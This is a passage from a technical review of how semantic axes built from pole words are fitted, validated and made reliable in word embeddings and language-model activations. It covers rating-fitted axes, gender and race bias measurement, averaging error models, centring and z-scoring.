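| Indoors–outdoors | 3 | 0.65 (sports) | −0.13 (professions) |
| Wealth | 5 | 0.53 (first names, professions) | 0.37 (clothing) |
| Cost | 3 | 0.02 (US states) | −0.16 (cities) |

Part of this pattern is explained by how widely the items vary on the feature being rated. Grand and colleagues chose 20 male names, 20 female names and 10 names used for both, so the names were almost certain to vary widely on gender. They also tried to balance the professions by gender stereotype, and professions had the second-highest correlation in the study, at 0.92. Removing the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 significant experiments lowered their median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. Agreement among the raters also fell, and the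 researchers found no sign that the correlations fell more than the agreement did.

Spread cannot explain the result for animals by weight, though. Animals range from ants to whales, yet the correlation was 0.07. For the same animals, the correlation for size was 0.67, and ratings of size and weight must be very similar. The embedding therefore contained much of the information needed to order animals by weight, but the weight axis did not capture it. Likewise, for clothing, the correlation was −0.09 on the cost axis but 0.37 on the closely related wealth axis.

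Grand and colleagues suggest that embeddings may miss properties that speakers describe inconsistently or seldom write about. That may be true of some scales, but for weight, the problem seems to be the pole words. "Light", for example, also refers to lamps and pale colours, so a direction built from it may have little to do with how much an animal weighs.

### Fitting an axis to ratings

If the embedding contains the information but the pole words miss it, human ratings might help find a better direction. Erk and Apidianaki (2024) tried this on Grand and colleagues' data in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*. They show that a pole-word axis can make large errors even on a scale where it correlates well with human ratings. Among 13 animals, the axis ranked "ant" third largest, behind "whale" and "mammoth" and ahead of "dog" and "seal".

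Their method searches for an axis **f** along which the words' positions follow the ratings. For words with vectors **w**ᵢ and average ratings *y*ᵢ, it tries to minimise

$$J_{\text{ratings}}=\sum_i\left(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{f}-c\,y_i-b\right)^2$$

The constants *c* and *b* convert between the rating scale and distances in the embedding. The objective is the sum of the squared differences between each word's position on the axis and the position predicted from its rating.

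Ratings alone do not determine an axis, because an axis in GloVe has 300 adjustable numbers and a typical category has 50 rated words, so many different axes fit the ratings perfectly. Erk and Apidianaki still got a perfect fit every time after shuffling the ratings among the words. Only performance on words held out from fitting is therefore evidence that an axis matches human ratings.

To choose among the many possible axes, they added a second term that penalises **f** for pointing away from the ordinary pole-word axis **a**:

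$$J=\alpha\,J_{\text{ratings}}+(1-\alpha)\left(1-\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{f})\right)$$

The weight α balances ratings against pole words, and low values worked well. The best version also treated the pole words as extra rated words, with ratings just beyond the two ends of the scale. In GloVe, pole words alone put 64% of pairs in the right order, ratings alone 54%, and the best combination 80%. The gain averaged 27 percentage points for the fifth of category–scale pairs on which pole words did worst, and under 2 points for the fifth on which they did best. On two further scales, word formality and complexity, pole words alone reached 73% and 74%, and the best combination did slightly worse.

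Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025), in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, replaced the squared gaps with a ranking loss. Since researchers mostly use axes to put items in order, this objective concerns order only. For every sampled pair in which people rated item *B* above item *A*, it asks that *B*'s score *s* exceed *A*'s by at least a margin *d*:

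$$J_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{(A,B)}\max\left(0,\;d-s_B+s_A\right)$$

This method doesn't need pole words. Suppose the margin is 0.2, people rate tigers as more dangerous than dolphins, and "dolphin" scores 0.5. If "tiger" scores 0.9, the pair adds nothing to the loss. If "tiger" scores 0.6, the order is right but the gap is too small, so the pair adds 0.1. If "tiger" scores 0.4, the order is wrong and the pair adds 0.3.

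### The size of the gain

Erk and Apidianaki counted two kinds of pairs together: pairs of held-out words, and pairs of one held-out word and one word used for fitting. Neu and colleagues tested all three methods on Grand and colleagues' data and also gave separate results for pairs of held-out words:

| Axis | Both words held out | At least one word held out |
|---|---|---|
| Pole words alone | 62.9% | 63.1% |
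| Ratings and pole words, squared gaps | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Ratings alone, ranking loss | 70.3% | 79.7% |

The last column makes the fitted axes look better than they are. An axis could place every fitted word correctly and put every held-out word in the middle because it has no information about them. A held-out word that belongs at the very top would be ordered correctly against only the lower half of the fitted words, so it would score 50%, while one that belongs in the middle would score 100%. The average over all positions is 75%. With 50 words, a fifth of them held out, this axis would score about 72% on the measure in the last column, not far below the fitted axes.

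The fairer estimate of the gain is therefore about 7 percentage points, from 63% to 70%. The 27-point gain on the hardest scales may also be overstated. For the cost of US states, for instance, pole words got 46% and the combined method 83%, but the empty axis would have accounted for most of that rise. Erk and Apidianaki's other measure gives better evidence that their axes learned something. The typical squared error on held-out words was 0.7, compared with about 1 for guessing the average rating for every word.

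Fitting works much better with more ratings. Neu and colleagues also fitted axes to ratings of 1,200 nouns on eight measures of animacy, such as whether the thing is alive and whether it can think. Correlations for held-out nouns ranged from 0.74 to 0.81. The two ways of counting pairs gave nearly identical results here, as expected when there are too many words for an axis with 300 numbers to fit perfectly. Some of this success again comes from the wide spread in animacy, since a list of concrete nouns includes both animals and tools.

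### What a fitted axis shows

When a fitted axis predicts ratings of held-out words, the embedding contains rating information in linear form, meaning that a weighted sum of a word's coordinates recovers some of it. The gain from 63% to 70% shows that, on at least some scales, embeddings contain linear information that subtracting pole words misses. A poor result for a pole-word axis is therefore weak evidence that an embedding lacks a concept.

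A fitted direction may not represent the rated property itself, because the fitting procedure uses anything that correlates with the ratings. An axis fitted to ratings of animals' intelligence could predict those ratings well by separating mammals from insects, without capturing anything more specific about intelligence. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) criticises researchers for a "prediction-as-explanation assumption", in which they treat successful prediction of a property from embeddings as proof that the model has internalised it.

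Fitted axes may also be narrower than their names suggest. Grand and colleagues used one intelligence axis for animals, names and professions, whereas Erk and Apidianaki fitted a new axis for each category, so their results do not show that a single direction for intelligence exists. When Neu and colleagues applied their noun axes to verbs, the four axes for mental animacy correlated at only 0.19 to 0.29 with ratings of how intentional the verb's action is.

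Human ratings are also not always the best standard. Neu and colleagues wanted to predict which English verbs can appear in phrases like "the frozen lake", a pattern that linguists connect with how deliberate an action is and whether it has a natural endpoint. Pole-word axes for these two properties predicted the pattern much better than people's ratings of the same verbs. The comparison favours the axes because the researchers had chosen the pole words to fit the pattern. But the ratings were also weakened because people seem to find it hard to judge whether a verb has an endpoint without seeing it in a sentence.

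The axis for deliberate action also turned out to measure something else, which Neu and colleagues conclude is animacy in a broad sense. They also conclude that the grammar depends on this broad animacy. The axis's best pole words included "you", "he" and "she", while "deliberate" and "intentional" did not help. It gave high scores to "snore" and "sneeze", which people do without meaning to.

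## How much does an axis depend on the pole words chosen?

The weight axis that failed on animals suggests that a few badly chosen words can spoil an axis. Researchers have also tested how much scores change when they replace one reasonable set of pole words with another. Scores change a great deal when each pole has only one word. Averaging many pairs makes scores much more stable, but it does not remove any error that all the pairs share.

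Most of these tests come from research on social bias, where an axis from "he" to "she" measures how strongly a word such as "surgeon" is associated with men or women in a body of text.

### Axes built from one pair

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions in an embedding trained on Google News. They used ten gender pairs one at a time, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and gal–guy. For each pair, they labelled every profession male or female by the sign of its score. They measured agreement between the ten sets of labels with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

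| Scoring rule | Agreement on labels (kappa) | Changes of pair that moved a score by over one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with one pole minus cosine with the other | 0.45 | 69% |
| Length along the axis | 0.42 | 66% |
| Share of male and female words among the nearest neighbours | 0.29 | 71% |

Only about a quarter of the professions got the same gender label from all ten word pairs, whether scored by cosine or by length. When scored by length, for example, "surgeon" leaned male on the she–he axis and female on the woman–man axis.

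The standard deviation in the last column describes the scores of about 48,000 common words on all ten pairs. Those scores were roughly normally distributed, so two picked at random would differ by more than one standard deviation about 48% of the time. A profession's scores on two gender pairs differed by that much more often, perhaps because words for people have larger scores on gender pairs than most words do.

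However, both measures can exaggerate how much the axes differ, because the position of zero is arbitrary. Two axes could put all 320 professions in the same order and still give many of them opposite signs, and shifting zero changes every score. Neither column measures how well the pairs agree on the order of the professions.

Changes in spelling also had large effects. Labels from a pair and from its capitalised form agreed with an average kappa of about 0.4, and for gal–guy and Gal–Guy the kappa was only 0.03. When words were scored by cosines on the she–he axis, "surgeon" was male and "surgeons" female. The plural is unlikely to have a different gender association, so differences like this are probably measurement errors.

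An and colleagues directly tested how well axes order words by sentiment. They built 100 axes, each from one positive and one negative pole word. On average, these axes scored a positive word above a negative one 78.2% of the time, but the result depended heavily on the pole words. Adding each pole word's ten nearest neighbours raised the average to 80.6%, and even the worst axis then stayed above 71%. However, Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) point out in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* that the neighbours can add unintended meanings.

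### Lists from published studies

Longer lists chosen by hand are the usual alternative, but researchers have little guidance on how to choose them. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of pole words, which they call seeds, from earlier research and tested how the choice of words affects measurements of bias. Van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from the paper's description, because the original code was not public, and reproduced most of the results.

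Van der Togt and colleagues compared six word lists that earlier papers had used to represent women. For each list, they averaged the word vectors and computed the cosine between the average and "unpleasantness" in embeddings trained on book reviews. The cosines varied greatly between lists, so a researcher could reach a different conclusion about the same reviews by using a list from a different paper. The lists are not perfect substitutes, though, since one consists of stereotypes of women and others consist of words that mean "female".

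Another experiment measured how well an axis separates its own pole words. The researchers ranked the whole vocabulary along the axis and defined coherence as the gap between the average ranks of the two poles. Coherence was low when the two lists of pole words had similar average vectors. It was especially low for lists of typically Black and typically white names, partly because some names were on both lists.

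The most coherent axes came from pairs of unrelated word lists, such as careers and clothing worn on the lower body. An axis between these two lists separates its pole words very well, but it does not measure anything that people would recognise as a scale. High coherence is therefore poor evidence that an axis is valid, although low coherence is a useful warning.

The way researchers pair the words can also matter. Pairing has no effect when they subtract one pole's average from the other's, but it can when they use principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the pairs' differences. When van der Togt and colleagues shuffled their gender pairs before using this method, the axis no longer separated male from female terms and ran from words such as "his" and "baseball" to words such as "mother" and "husband". However, Stoltz, Taylor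 and Dudley (2024) note in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis* that principal component analysis can show whether a single direction summarises the pairs adequately.

### Random numbers, scoring rules and pairs

Besides comparing scoring rules, Du and colleagues measured two other kinds of reliability. They trained 32 embeddings for each combination of two training methods and three bodies of text, two from Reddit forums and one from Wikipedia. The 32 embeddings differed only in the random numbers used in training. They then scored words on 23 gender pairs.

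| What changes | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers used in training | Intraclass correlation | Above 0.6 for most words and most pairs |
| Scoring rule | Intraclass correlation | Low for most words and most pairs, although scores from any two rules correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Gender pair | Cronbach's alpha | Generally 0.7 or more |

An intraclass correlation near 1 means that almost none of the variation in scores comes from the factor that was changed. Du and colleagues cite a guideline under which values between 0.5 and 0.75 are moderate. Low values were more common among rare words. In one set of embeddings, only 0.1% of words in the full vocabulary had values below 0.5, but this was ten times the share among 10,000 common words.

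The low agreement between scoring rules is compatible with their high correlations. Du and colleagues calculated agreement for each word separately across the 23 pairs, so a low value means the rules disagree about which pairs make that word look more masculine. The high correlations suggest the rules agree much better on which words are more masculine than others.

The result for gender pairs seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that single pairs often disagree. But alpha describes the reliability of the average over all the pairs. If *k* pairs give scores with equal variance and an average correlation of *r* with each other, then

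$$\alpha=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With 23 pairs, an alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation between pairs of only about 0.09. The average of the pairs can therefore be fairly reliable even when individual pairs give very different results.

### Why pole words disagree

Antonyms tend to have similar vectors because people use them in similar contexts. Stoltz and colleagues give the example of poverty and wealth: people who write about either one also write about money. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of *c*, the difference has length

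$$d=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

The difference between two unit-length pole vectors has a length of 1.41 for unrelated words with a cosine of 0, 0.63 for antonyms with a cosine of 0.8, and 0.32 for antonyms with a cosine of 0.95.

A short difference is easily swamped by errors. Suppose each vector contains a random error of length 0.2 that is perpendicular to everything else. Subtraction does not cancel the two errors, so the measured difference has a cosine of

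$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+2(0.2)^2}}$$

with the true one. That is 0.98 for the unrelated words, 0.91 for the antonyms with a cosine of 0.8 and only 0.75 for those with a cosine of 0.95. This is a likely reason why similar lists gave less coherent axes. It also creates a dilemma, because close antonyms are the pairs whose difference is most specific to the intended contrast.

A pole word can also have several meanings, which a word embedding combines in one vector. The vector for "hard" reflects both firmness and difficulty. Subtracting "soft" cancels much of what the two words share as descriptions of materials, but some of the difficulty meaning stays in the axis because "soft" is not the usual opposite of "difficult". The near-zero agreement between gal–guy and Gal–Guy may have a similar cause, since "Guy" with a capital letter is often a first name.

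Retraining cannot reveal that a word's vector mixes two meanings, because the mixed vector can come out the same way every time. In Du and colleagues' data, a word's number of senses explained almost none of the variation in how repeatable its scores were.

Word frequency also affects a vector's length and direction, because training adjusts a common word's vector far more often than a rare word's. If one pole has common words such as "big" and the other has rare words such as "minuscule", the axis will partly separate words by frequency. Du and colleagues found that scores were more repeatable for frequent words and for words with short vectors. They studied the words being scored, but a pole word with an unstable vector makes every score on the axis less stable.

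Finally, retraining an embedding changes the word vectors. The choice of training method accounted for 18% of the variation in how repeatable words' scores were, and the choice of text for only 1%. Changing only the random numbers used in training is a mild test, because the text stays the same. Van der Togt and colleagues trained 20 embeddings on different random samples of documents from each collection, which also shows how much the results depend on which documents are included.

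### What averaging repairs

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how many pairs an axis might need. Suppose each pair's difference vector is the sum of a shared part **s** of length 1, which is the intended contrast, and a random part of length 3. The random parts are perpendicular to **s** and to one another.

Averaging *n* pairs leaves **s** unchanged. The random parts partly cancel, and their average has a length of 3/√*n*. The cosine between the resulting axis and the intended contrast is therefore

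$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9/n}}$$

Now suppose that two researchers each build an axis from *n* pairs, with no pairs in common. The dot product of their axes is 1, since only the shared part contributes, and each axis has a length of √(1 + 9/*n*). The cosine between the two axes is

$$\frac{1}{1+9/n}$$

| Pairs per axis | Cosine with the intended contrast | Cosine between two independent axes |
|---|---|---|
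| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 23 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Two axes, each built from ten word pairs, have a cosine of only about 0.53 with each other, even though each has a cosine of 0.73 with the contrast both were meant to capture. Comparing two axes with each other therefore makes each one look further from the target than it is.

The last column follows the same formula as Cronbach's alpha, with *r* equal to 0.10, because if word vectors spread equally in all directions, the correlation between words' positions along two axes equals the cosine between the axes. The model roughly reproduces the pattern found in real embeddings, where single gender pairs often disagree but the average of 23 pairs is fairly reliable.

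It also helps explain why small random samples of journals were enough to reproduce the journal axes.

Real pole words rarely have independent errors. Ten near-synonyms of "big" occur in similar contexts and so tend to have similar errors, so adding them helps less than the model predicts. This may be one reason why adding ten neighbours per pole improved An and colleagues' average result by only 2.4 percentage points.

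### What averaging cannot repair

Suppose every pair's difference also contains the same error **b**, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to **s**. Averaging does not change **b**, so as the number of pairs grows, the axis approaches **s** + **b**, whose cosine with **s** is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

| Pairs per axis | Cosine with the intended contrast, with a shared error | Cosine between two independent axes, with a shared error |
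|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

With ten pairs, the shared error lowers the axis's cosine with the intended contrast from 0.73 to 0.59, but it raises the agreement between two axes from 0.53 to 0.69. The axis becomes more reliable but less valid. With a hundred pairs, two researchers would get almost identical axes, both 46 degrees away from the contrast they intended.

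The replication of *Bad Seeds* contains a likely example of such an error. In an embedding trained on *New York Times* articles from April to June 2016, the male end of a gender axis included "his" and "himself", but also "pitcher", "catcher" and "pitching". The female end included "she", "pregnant", "prescription" and "food". The newspaper was covering the baseball season, and professional baseball players are men, so the baseball coverage probably influenced the vectors for male words. Adding more male words from the same articles would do little to remove this influence.

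Whether the high score for "pitcher" is an error depends on what the axis is for. The score is useful for finding out which topics the newspaper associated with men in those months. It would be misleading if the axis were supposed to measure how masculine people consider a word, because words such as "inning" and "glove" could then score as masculine just for being about baseball.

Human judgements can reveal errors that axes share, which comparing the axes with each other would miss. Zhang and colleagues checked their gender measures against personality traits that psychologists had classified as stereotypically masculine or feminine, and against animal names with a definite sex, such as "lioness". They concluded that the measures could not accurately predict either. The measures used one word pair at a time, so the failures combine random and shared errors. Kozlowski and colleagues found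 much better matches in their survey, but they averaged several pairs and used items chosen to differ widely.

### Measures for choosing pole words

Several researchers have tried to replace intuition with a measure that users can compute before relying on an axis. In *Forging Better Axes* (2023), Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston compared such measures by how well they explain an axis's accuracy. They found that PairDir, which measures how nearly parallel the difference vectors of the pole-word pairs are, consistently outperformed the others. The R function *test_anchors* computes PairDir.

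The averaging model suggests why parallelism should help. The average cosine between two pairs' differences is *r* in the formula for alpha, and a higher *r* means that fewer pairs are enough for a stable axis. A researcher can find and drop a pair whose difference points in a very different direction from the others. People who build directions from pairs of texts in a language model can apply the same check.

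But parallelism can't be used to tell the intended contrast from a shared error, because both make the pairs more parallel. In the model, adding the shared error raises the average cosine between pairs from 0.10 to 0.18, even though it makes the axis worse. PairDir probably succeeded because random errors varied more than shared errors across the word lists Boutyline and Johnston tested. It would be less reliable for a list whose pairs all come from one topic.

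In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026), Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues proposed a different measure, the anchor reliability coefficient, or relco ("anchor" is another name for a pole word). A program creates a series of artificial documents, each of which is just a set of word proportions. The first documents consist mainly of anchor words, and the share of anchor words falls in later ones. The program then computes each document's similarity to the axis and fits a straight line that predicts this similarity from the share of anchor words. The coefficient is the slope of that line.

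For example, if the similarity rises from 0.1 for a document without anchor words to 0.5 for one made entirely of them, the slope is 0.4. A slope near zero would mean the anchor words are hardly closer to the axis than other words. Unlike PairDir, the measure does not need pairs and also works for a single list that defines one concept. Taylor and colleagues validated it on individual words, using dictionaries compiled by experts and by crowdworkers, and on social media posts annotated by experts.

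A positive slope doesn't show that an axis is meaningful, because the anchor words help define the axis. Suppose an axis has five unrelated words at each pole, with vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another. Each word from the positive pole still has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with the axis. Most other words in a large embedding would score close to zero, so the slope would be positive even though the axis is meaningless. A slope should therefore be compared with the slope that arbitrary anchor words would give, and Taylor and colleagues supply baselines and a statistical test for judging its size. The coherence measure from *Bad Seeds* is inflated for the same reason.

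### Poles of unequal weight

The recipe treats the two poles alike, and researchers often choose equal numbers of words for each. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) questions whether this makes the poles equally informative. The study built race axes in three embeddings, using African and European names from an earlier study, *Anchoring race*. That earlier study found that researchers often rely on intuition when they choose words for race axes, and it proposed statistical measures to help them choose.

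The researchers placed 180 everyday words with no obvious link to race on these axes. In an embedding trained largely on Wikipedia and news, at least 99% of the words fell on the European side, with average scores between −0.24 and −0.31. The skew was much smaller in embeddings trained on South African news and on Google News. With all the names combined, the average score in both was about −0.04. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with a random 80% of the names, and the skew had the same direction every time in all three embeddings.

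*Whose Centre Holds?* interprets the skew as evidence that whiteness is the unmarked norm in the texts, so that ordinary words lie closer to European names. That may be true, but neutral words often score above or below zero on axes unrelated to race. "Stone" scored 0.181 on the good–bad axis described earlier. A skew will appear whenever one pole is closer than the other to the average of the whole vocabulary, which could happen for several reasons, including how often the names occur and in what kind of text. As with the journal axes, random resampling cannot separate these explanations.

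The researchers found that word frequency explained less than 17% of the variation in the neutral words' scores. When they used 189 rare words instead, the skew remained strong in the Wikipedia and news embedding, almost vanished in the South African one and shifted slightly towards the African side in Google News. Frequency is therefore unlikely to explain the largest skew, although it may explain much of the small ones. An axis from common to rare European names would be a useful comparison, since any skew on it could not come from race. The list of neutral words is also a weakness, because the five people who rated the words for neutrality agreed no better than chance.

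The study also found that one pole can dominate the scores. For a word vector **w** of length 1 and poles with average vectors **p** and **q**, the score is proportional to **w**·**p** − **w**·**q**. Suppose the two terms are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05 across words. Their variances are 0.0100 and 0.0025, so similarity to the first pole explains 80% of the variance in the scores.

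The real differences were sometimes that large. On the axis from Nigerian to European names in the Google News embedding, the Nigerian names explained 62 percentage points more of the variation than the European names did. In the South African embedding, the European names explained more. In 87% of comparisons, the pole with the wider spread of similarities explained more of the variation, as expected from the arithmetic.

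This imbalance can arise on any axis, and adding words to the weaker pole won't necessarily correct it. Reporting each word's similarity to both poles, along with its axis score, would show how much each pole contributes.

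## What changes when the method moves to a model's activations?

Activations depend on context, so an axis built from them depends on more than the choice of pole words. Activations also share large components, which can distort the scores even when the axis is sound.

### Three ways to carry an axis over

"Carrying an axis over" to a language model can mean three different things, and researchers have tested them very unevenly.

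One is to take vectors from word2vec and put them into the model. As with journal embeddings from different decades, the coordinates do not match, so this needs a learned map. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, built one for BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. They started from word2vec-style vectors **e**(*x*) for words and Wikipedia entries. For the words that BERT's token table also contains, with vectors **b**(*x*), they chose the matrix **W** that minimises

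$$\sum_x\left\|\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{e}(x)-\mathbf{b}(x)\right\|^2$$

They then applied **W** to the Wikipedia entries, which BERT's table lacks, and fed the results to BERT without retraining it. On a set of factual questions, the share of correct first answers rose from 29% to 36%. For example, BERT alone gave Italian as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. With the added vector, it answered French. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) used the same kind of map to convert GloVe vectors of 300 numbers into the 768-number vectors that BERT needs.

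Both studies moved items rather than axes. An axis would move with its poles, since **W**(**p** − **q**) = **Wp** − **Wq**. But **W** need not preserve angles, so an item's cosine with the axis could change. The nearest test with directions is between language models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fitted a map on the vectors of 100,000 tokens and used it to carry steering directions from small Llama 3 models to a larger one, where they still worked. Those models belong to one family and split text into the same tokens, so the result is weak evidence about transfers involving word2vec.

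Another possibility is to build an axis in the model's own token embedding table and use it at later layers. This is plausible because layers add to a vector instead of replacing it. If **e** is a token's row in the table and Δ₁ … Δ_ℓ are the updates up to layer ℓ, the dot product with an axis **a** is

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell\cdot\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{a}+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Delta_k\cdot\mathbf{a}$$

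The original score is still in the sum, but the updates may outweigh it. No published study seems to have tested this directly for a semantic axis, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) computed the difference in means for the same concept at successive layers. The directions at the start and end of the layers where the concept takes shape had an average cosine of 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that the tuned lens, a tool for reading predictions from intermediate layers, needs a separate map for each layer because directions change between layers. Even a linear map for each layer may be only approximate. In two small Pythia models, *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) found that a quadratic formula described the movement from layer to layer better than a linear one at every layer.

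The remaining option is to rebuild the axis with the same method, using activations from the layer of interest. Most work on concept directions does this, and it is the only one of the three options that researchers have tested properly with semantic axes. It avoids mismatched coordinates but requires several new choices.

### Tokens, templates and layers

Language models split many words into several tokens, so these words have no vector of their own. In LLaMA-2, for example, "princess" consists of the tokens "prin" and "cess". *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) looked up about 9,400 words from a list of synonyms and antonyms. Word2vec had 9,056 of them, but only 4,783 were single tokens in BERT. Researchers can average the activations of a word's tokens or leave such words out, but leaving them out shortens the lists. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis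 and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) left them out and had only 11 male–female pairs. Single tokens can also be ambiguous. For example, the token for French "est" ("east") is also part of English "estuary".

Results can also depend on which token's activation is used. Most current models process text from left to right, so in "a hard mattress" the activation for "hard" can't reflect the word "mattress". Researchers therefore often use the activation of the last token or average the activations of all tokens in the text. Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, compared the two methods on phrases that become more specific, such as "report", "audit report" and "environmental audit report". With averaged activations, different wordings clustered more tightly as the phrases became more specific. Last-token activations showed a different pattern, so a result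 from one method may not hold for the other.

The surrounding sentence is a further choice. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to identify the relation between two words from the activations of a sentence like "The word happy relates to sad". The five options were synonyms, antonyms, a general term followed by an example, the reverse, and no relation. In Llama 3.1, they then changed the template without retraining the probes:

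| Template | Accuracy, average over layers | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same templates as in training | 72% | 84% |
| "A occurs with B" | 47% | 92% |
| The two words alone | 55% | 74% |

Diera and Scherp conclude that the information mostly survives a change of template and that the probes are just badly calibrated for the new one. The best-layer results support this, but choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes the probes look better. Anyone who must choose a layer in advance should expect results closer to the averages.

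Researchers usually use a model's middle layers. According to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), early layers group tokens by surface form and late layers work towards predicting the next token. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists several studies, on topics including sentiment and political perspective, in which probes and steering worked best around the middle. In one 28-layer model, the 15th layer worked best.

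For antonymy, the evidence for the middle layers is weaker than it looks. Diera and Scherp's probes recognised antonyms with the following accuracy, where guessing would give 20%:

| Model | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-2 | 68% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 98% |

They located the signal by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by probe accuracy, and got a value near the middle for every relation and model. But accuracy was nearly the same at every layer, and equal accuracy would put the average exactly in the middle even without a peak there. The most accurate layer varied between models and relations, with wide error margins. A probe can seemingly detect antonymy at most layers, with at most a mild peak in accuracy.

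Recognising that two words are opposites is also different from placing words on a scale between them. Luisto trained a linear classifier to tell antonym pairs from synonym pairs by the difference between the two words' vectors, and it did about as well as guessing. This is expected, because "hard" minus "soft" and "soft" minus "hard" are both examples of antonymy but point opposite ways, so no direction can give both a positive score. Diera and Scherp's probes could avoid the problem because they were applied to a whole sentence, after the model had combined information from both words. So a model can have a clear hard–soft axis without any direction for "being opposites", and a good antonymy probe doesn't guarantee good axes.

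### The offset that subtraction leaves behind

Diera and Scherp also compared the words directly, using cosine similarity. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, the similarities for synonyms and antonyms became almost the same in the middle layers, even though the probes could still tell the relations apart. This would happen if nearly all activations shared a large component.

Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared offset **m** and a part **x** of its own. Subtracting the average of one pole from the average of the other cancels **m**, so the axis **a** is free of it. But nobody subtracts anything from the item being scored:

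$$\cos(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{x},\,\mathbf{a})=\frac{\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{a}\|}$$

The term **m**·**a** shifts every item's dot product by the same amount, which moves zero but not the order. The length in the denominator does more damage. In this example, the offset is (2, 10) and the axis runs along the first coordinate:

| Item | Own part | Activation | Cosine without the offset | Cosine with the offset |
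|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hard" | (1, 0) | (3, 10) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| "soft" | (−1, 0) | (1, 10) | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| a third item | (0.8, −5) | (2.8, 5) | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The activations for "hard" and "soft" have a cosine of 0.98, although the parts specific to each word are exact opposites. Both words now score as positive. The third item scores higher than "hard", but only because its own part happens to cancel half of the offset, which shortens its vector.

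Centring, which subtracts the average activation of a large and varied sample from every item, solves this. It does not remove strong directions along which activations differ for irrelevant reasons. Godoy Ortiz studied 1,200 sentences in five languages and found that a few dominant directions mostly encoded features such as the language. These directions had to be removed before cosine similarity was highest between sentences with the same meaning, lower between sentences from the same domain, and lowest between unrelated sentences. This ordering appeared in a band of layers in all four models.

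### Very large coordinates, and axes from BERT

A few coordinates of an activation can also have far larger values than the rest. Suppose 767 of 768 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has one of 50. After centring, that coordinate accounts for about 77% of the average squared length, so cosines mostly depend on it. A chance difference between the poles in this coordinate can dominate the axis. The simplest remedy is z-scoring, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation.

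In 2022, Lucy and colleagues tested z-scoring in an early study that rebuilt semantic axes from contextual vectors. They took groups of similar adjectives and their opposites from WordNet, a database of word relations, to form 723 axes with nearly ten adjectives per pole. For each adjective, they collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and joined the activations from BERT's last four layers.

Lucy and colleagues mainly changed how the sentences were chosen. Many sentences make sense with either of two opposite adjectives, which brings the poles of the axis closer together. To avoid this, they hid the adjective and had BERT predict it. They discarded sentences where antonyms were more probable than synonyms and kept the 100 where synonyms were most probable. "The pillow was as ___ as a feather" would be a good sentence for "soft" by this rule.

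They checked each axis for consistency by leaving out one adjective at a time and computing its cosine with the axis built from the others. The cosine counted as positive if the adjective fell on the side of its own pole. Three students also judged the axes on 300 occupations. For each group of occupations, such as sports or science, the students ranked the five methods by how relevant the top three poles were.

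| Vectors | Average consistency | Consistent axes | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 | 3.49 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 | 3.58 |
| BERT, random sentences, z-scored | 0.111 | 468 | 2.64 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 | 3.33 |
| BERT, selected sentences, z-scored | 0.133 | 512 | 1.97 |

Replacing GloVe with BERT without other changes made the axes less consistent. Z-scoring improved BERT's human ranking more than selecting sentences did, and it slightly lowered the consistency of GloVe axes, which suggests that it corrects a problem specific to activations. The best BERT method clearly beat GloVe in the human ranking but produced only nine more consistent axes. Its consistency also comes partly from how the sentences are selected, since sentences that suit all the synonyms at a pole tend to give those synonyms similar activations.

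The students judged relevance, a looser standard than the ratings in Grand and colleagues' experiments. For example, health occupations landed near "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work with illness.

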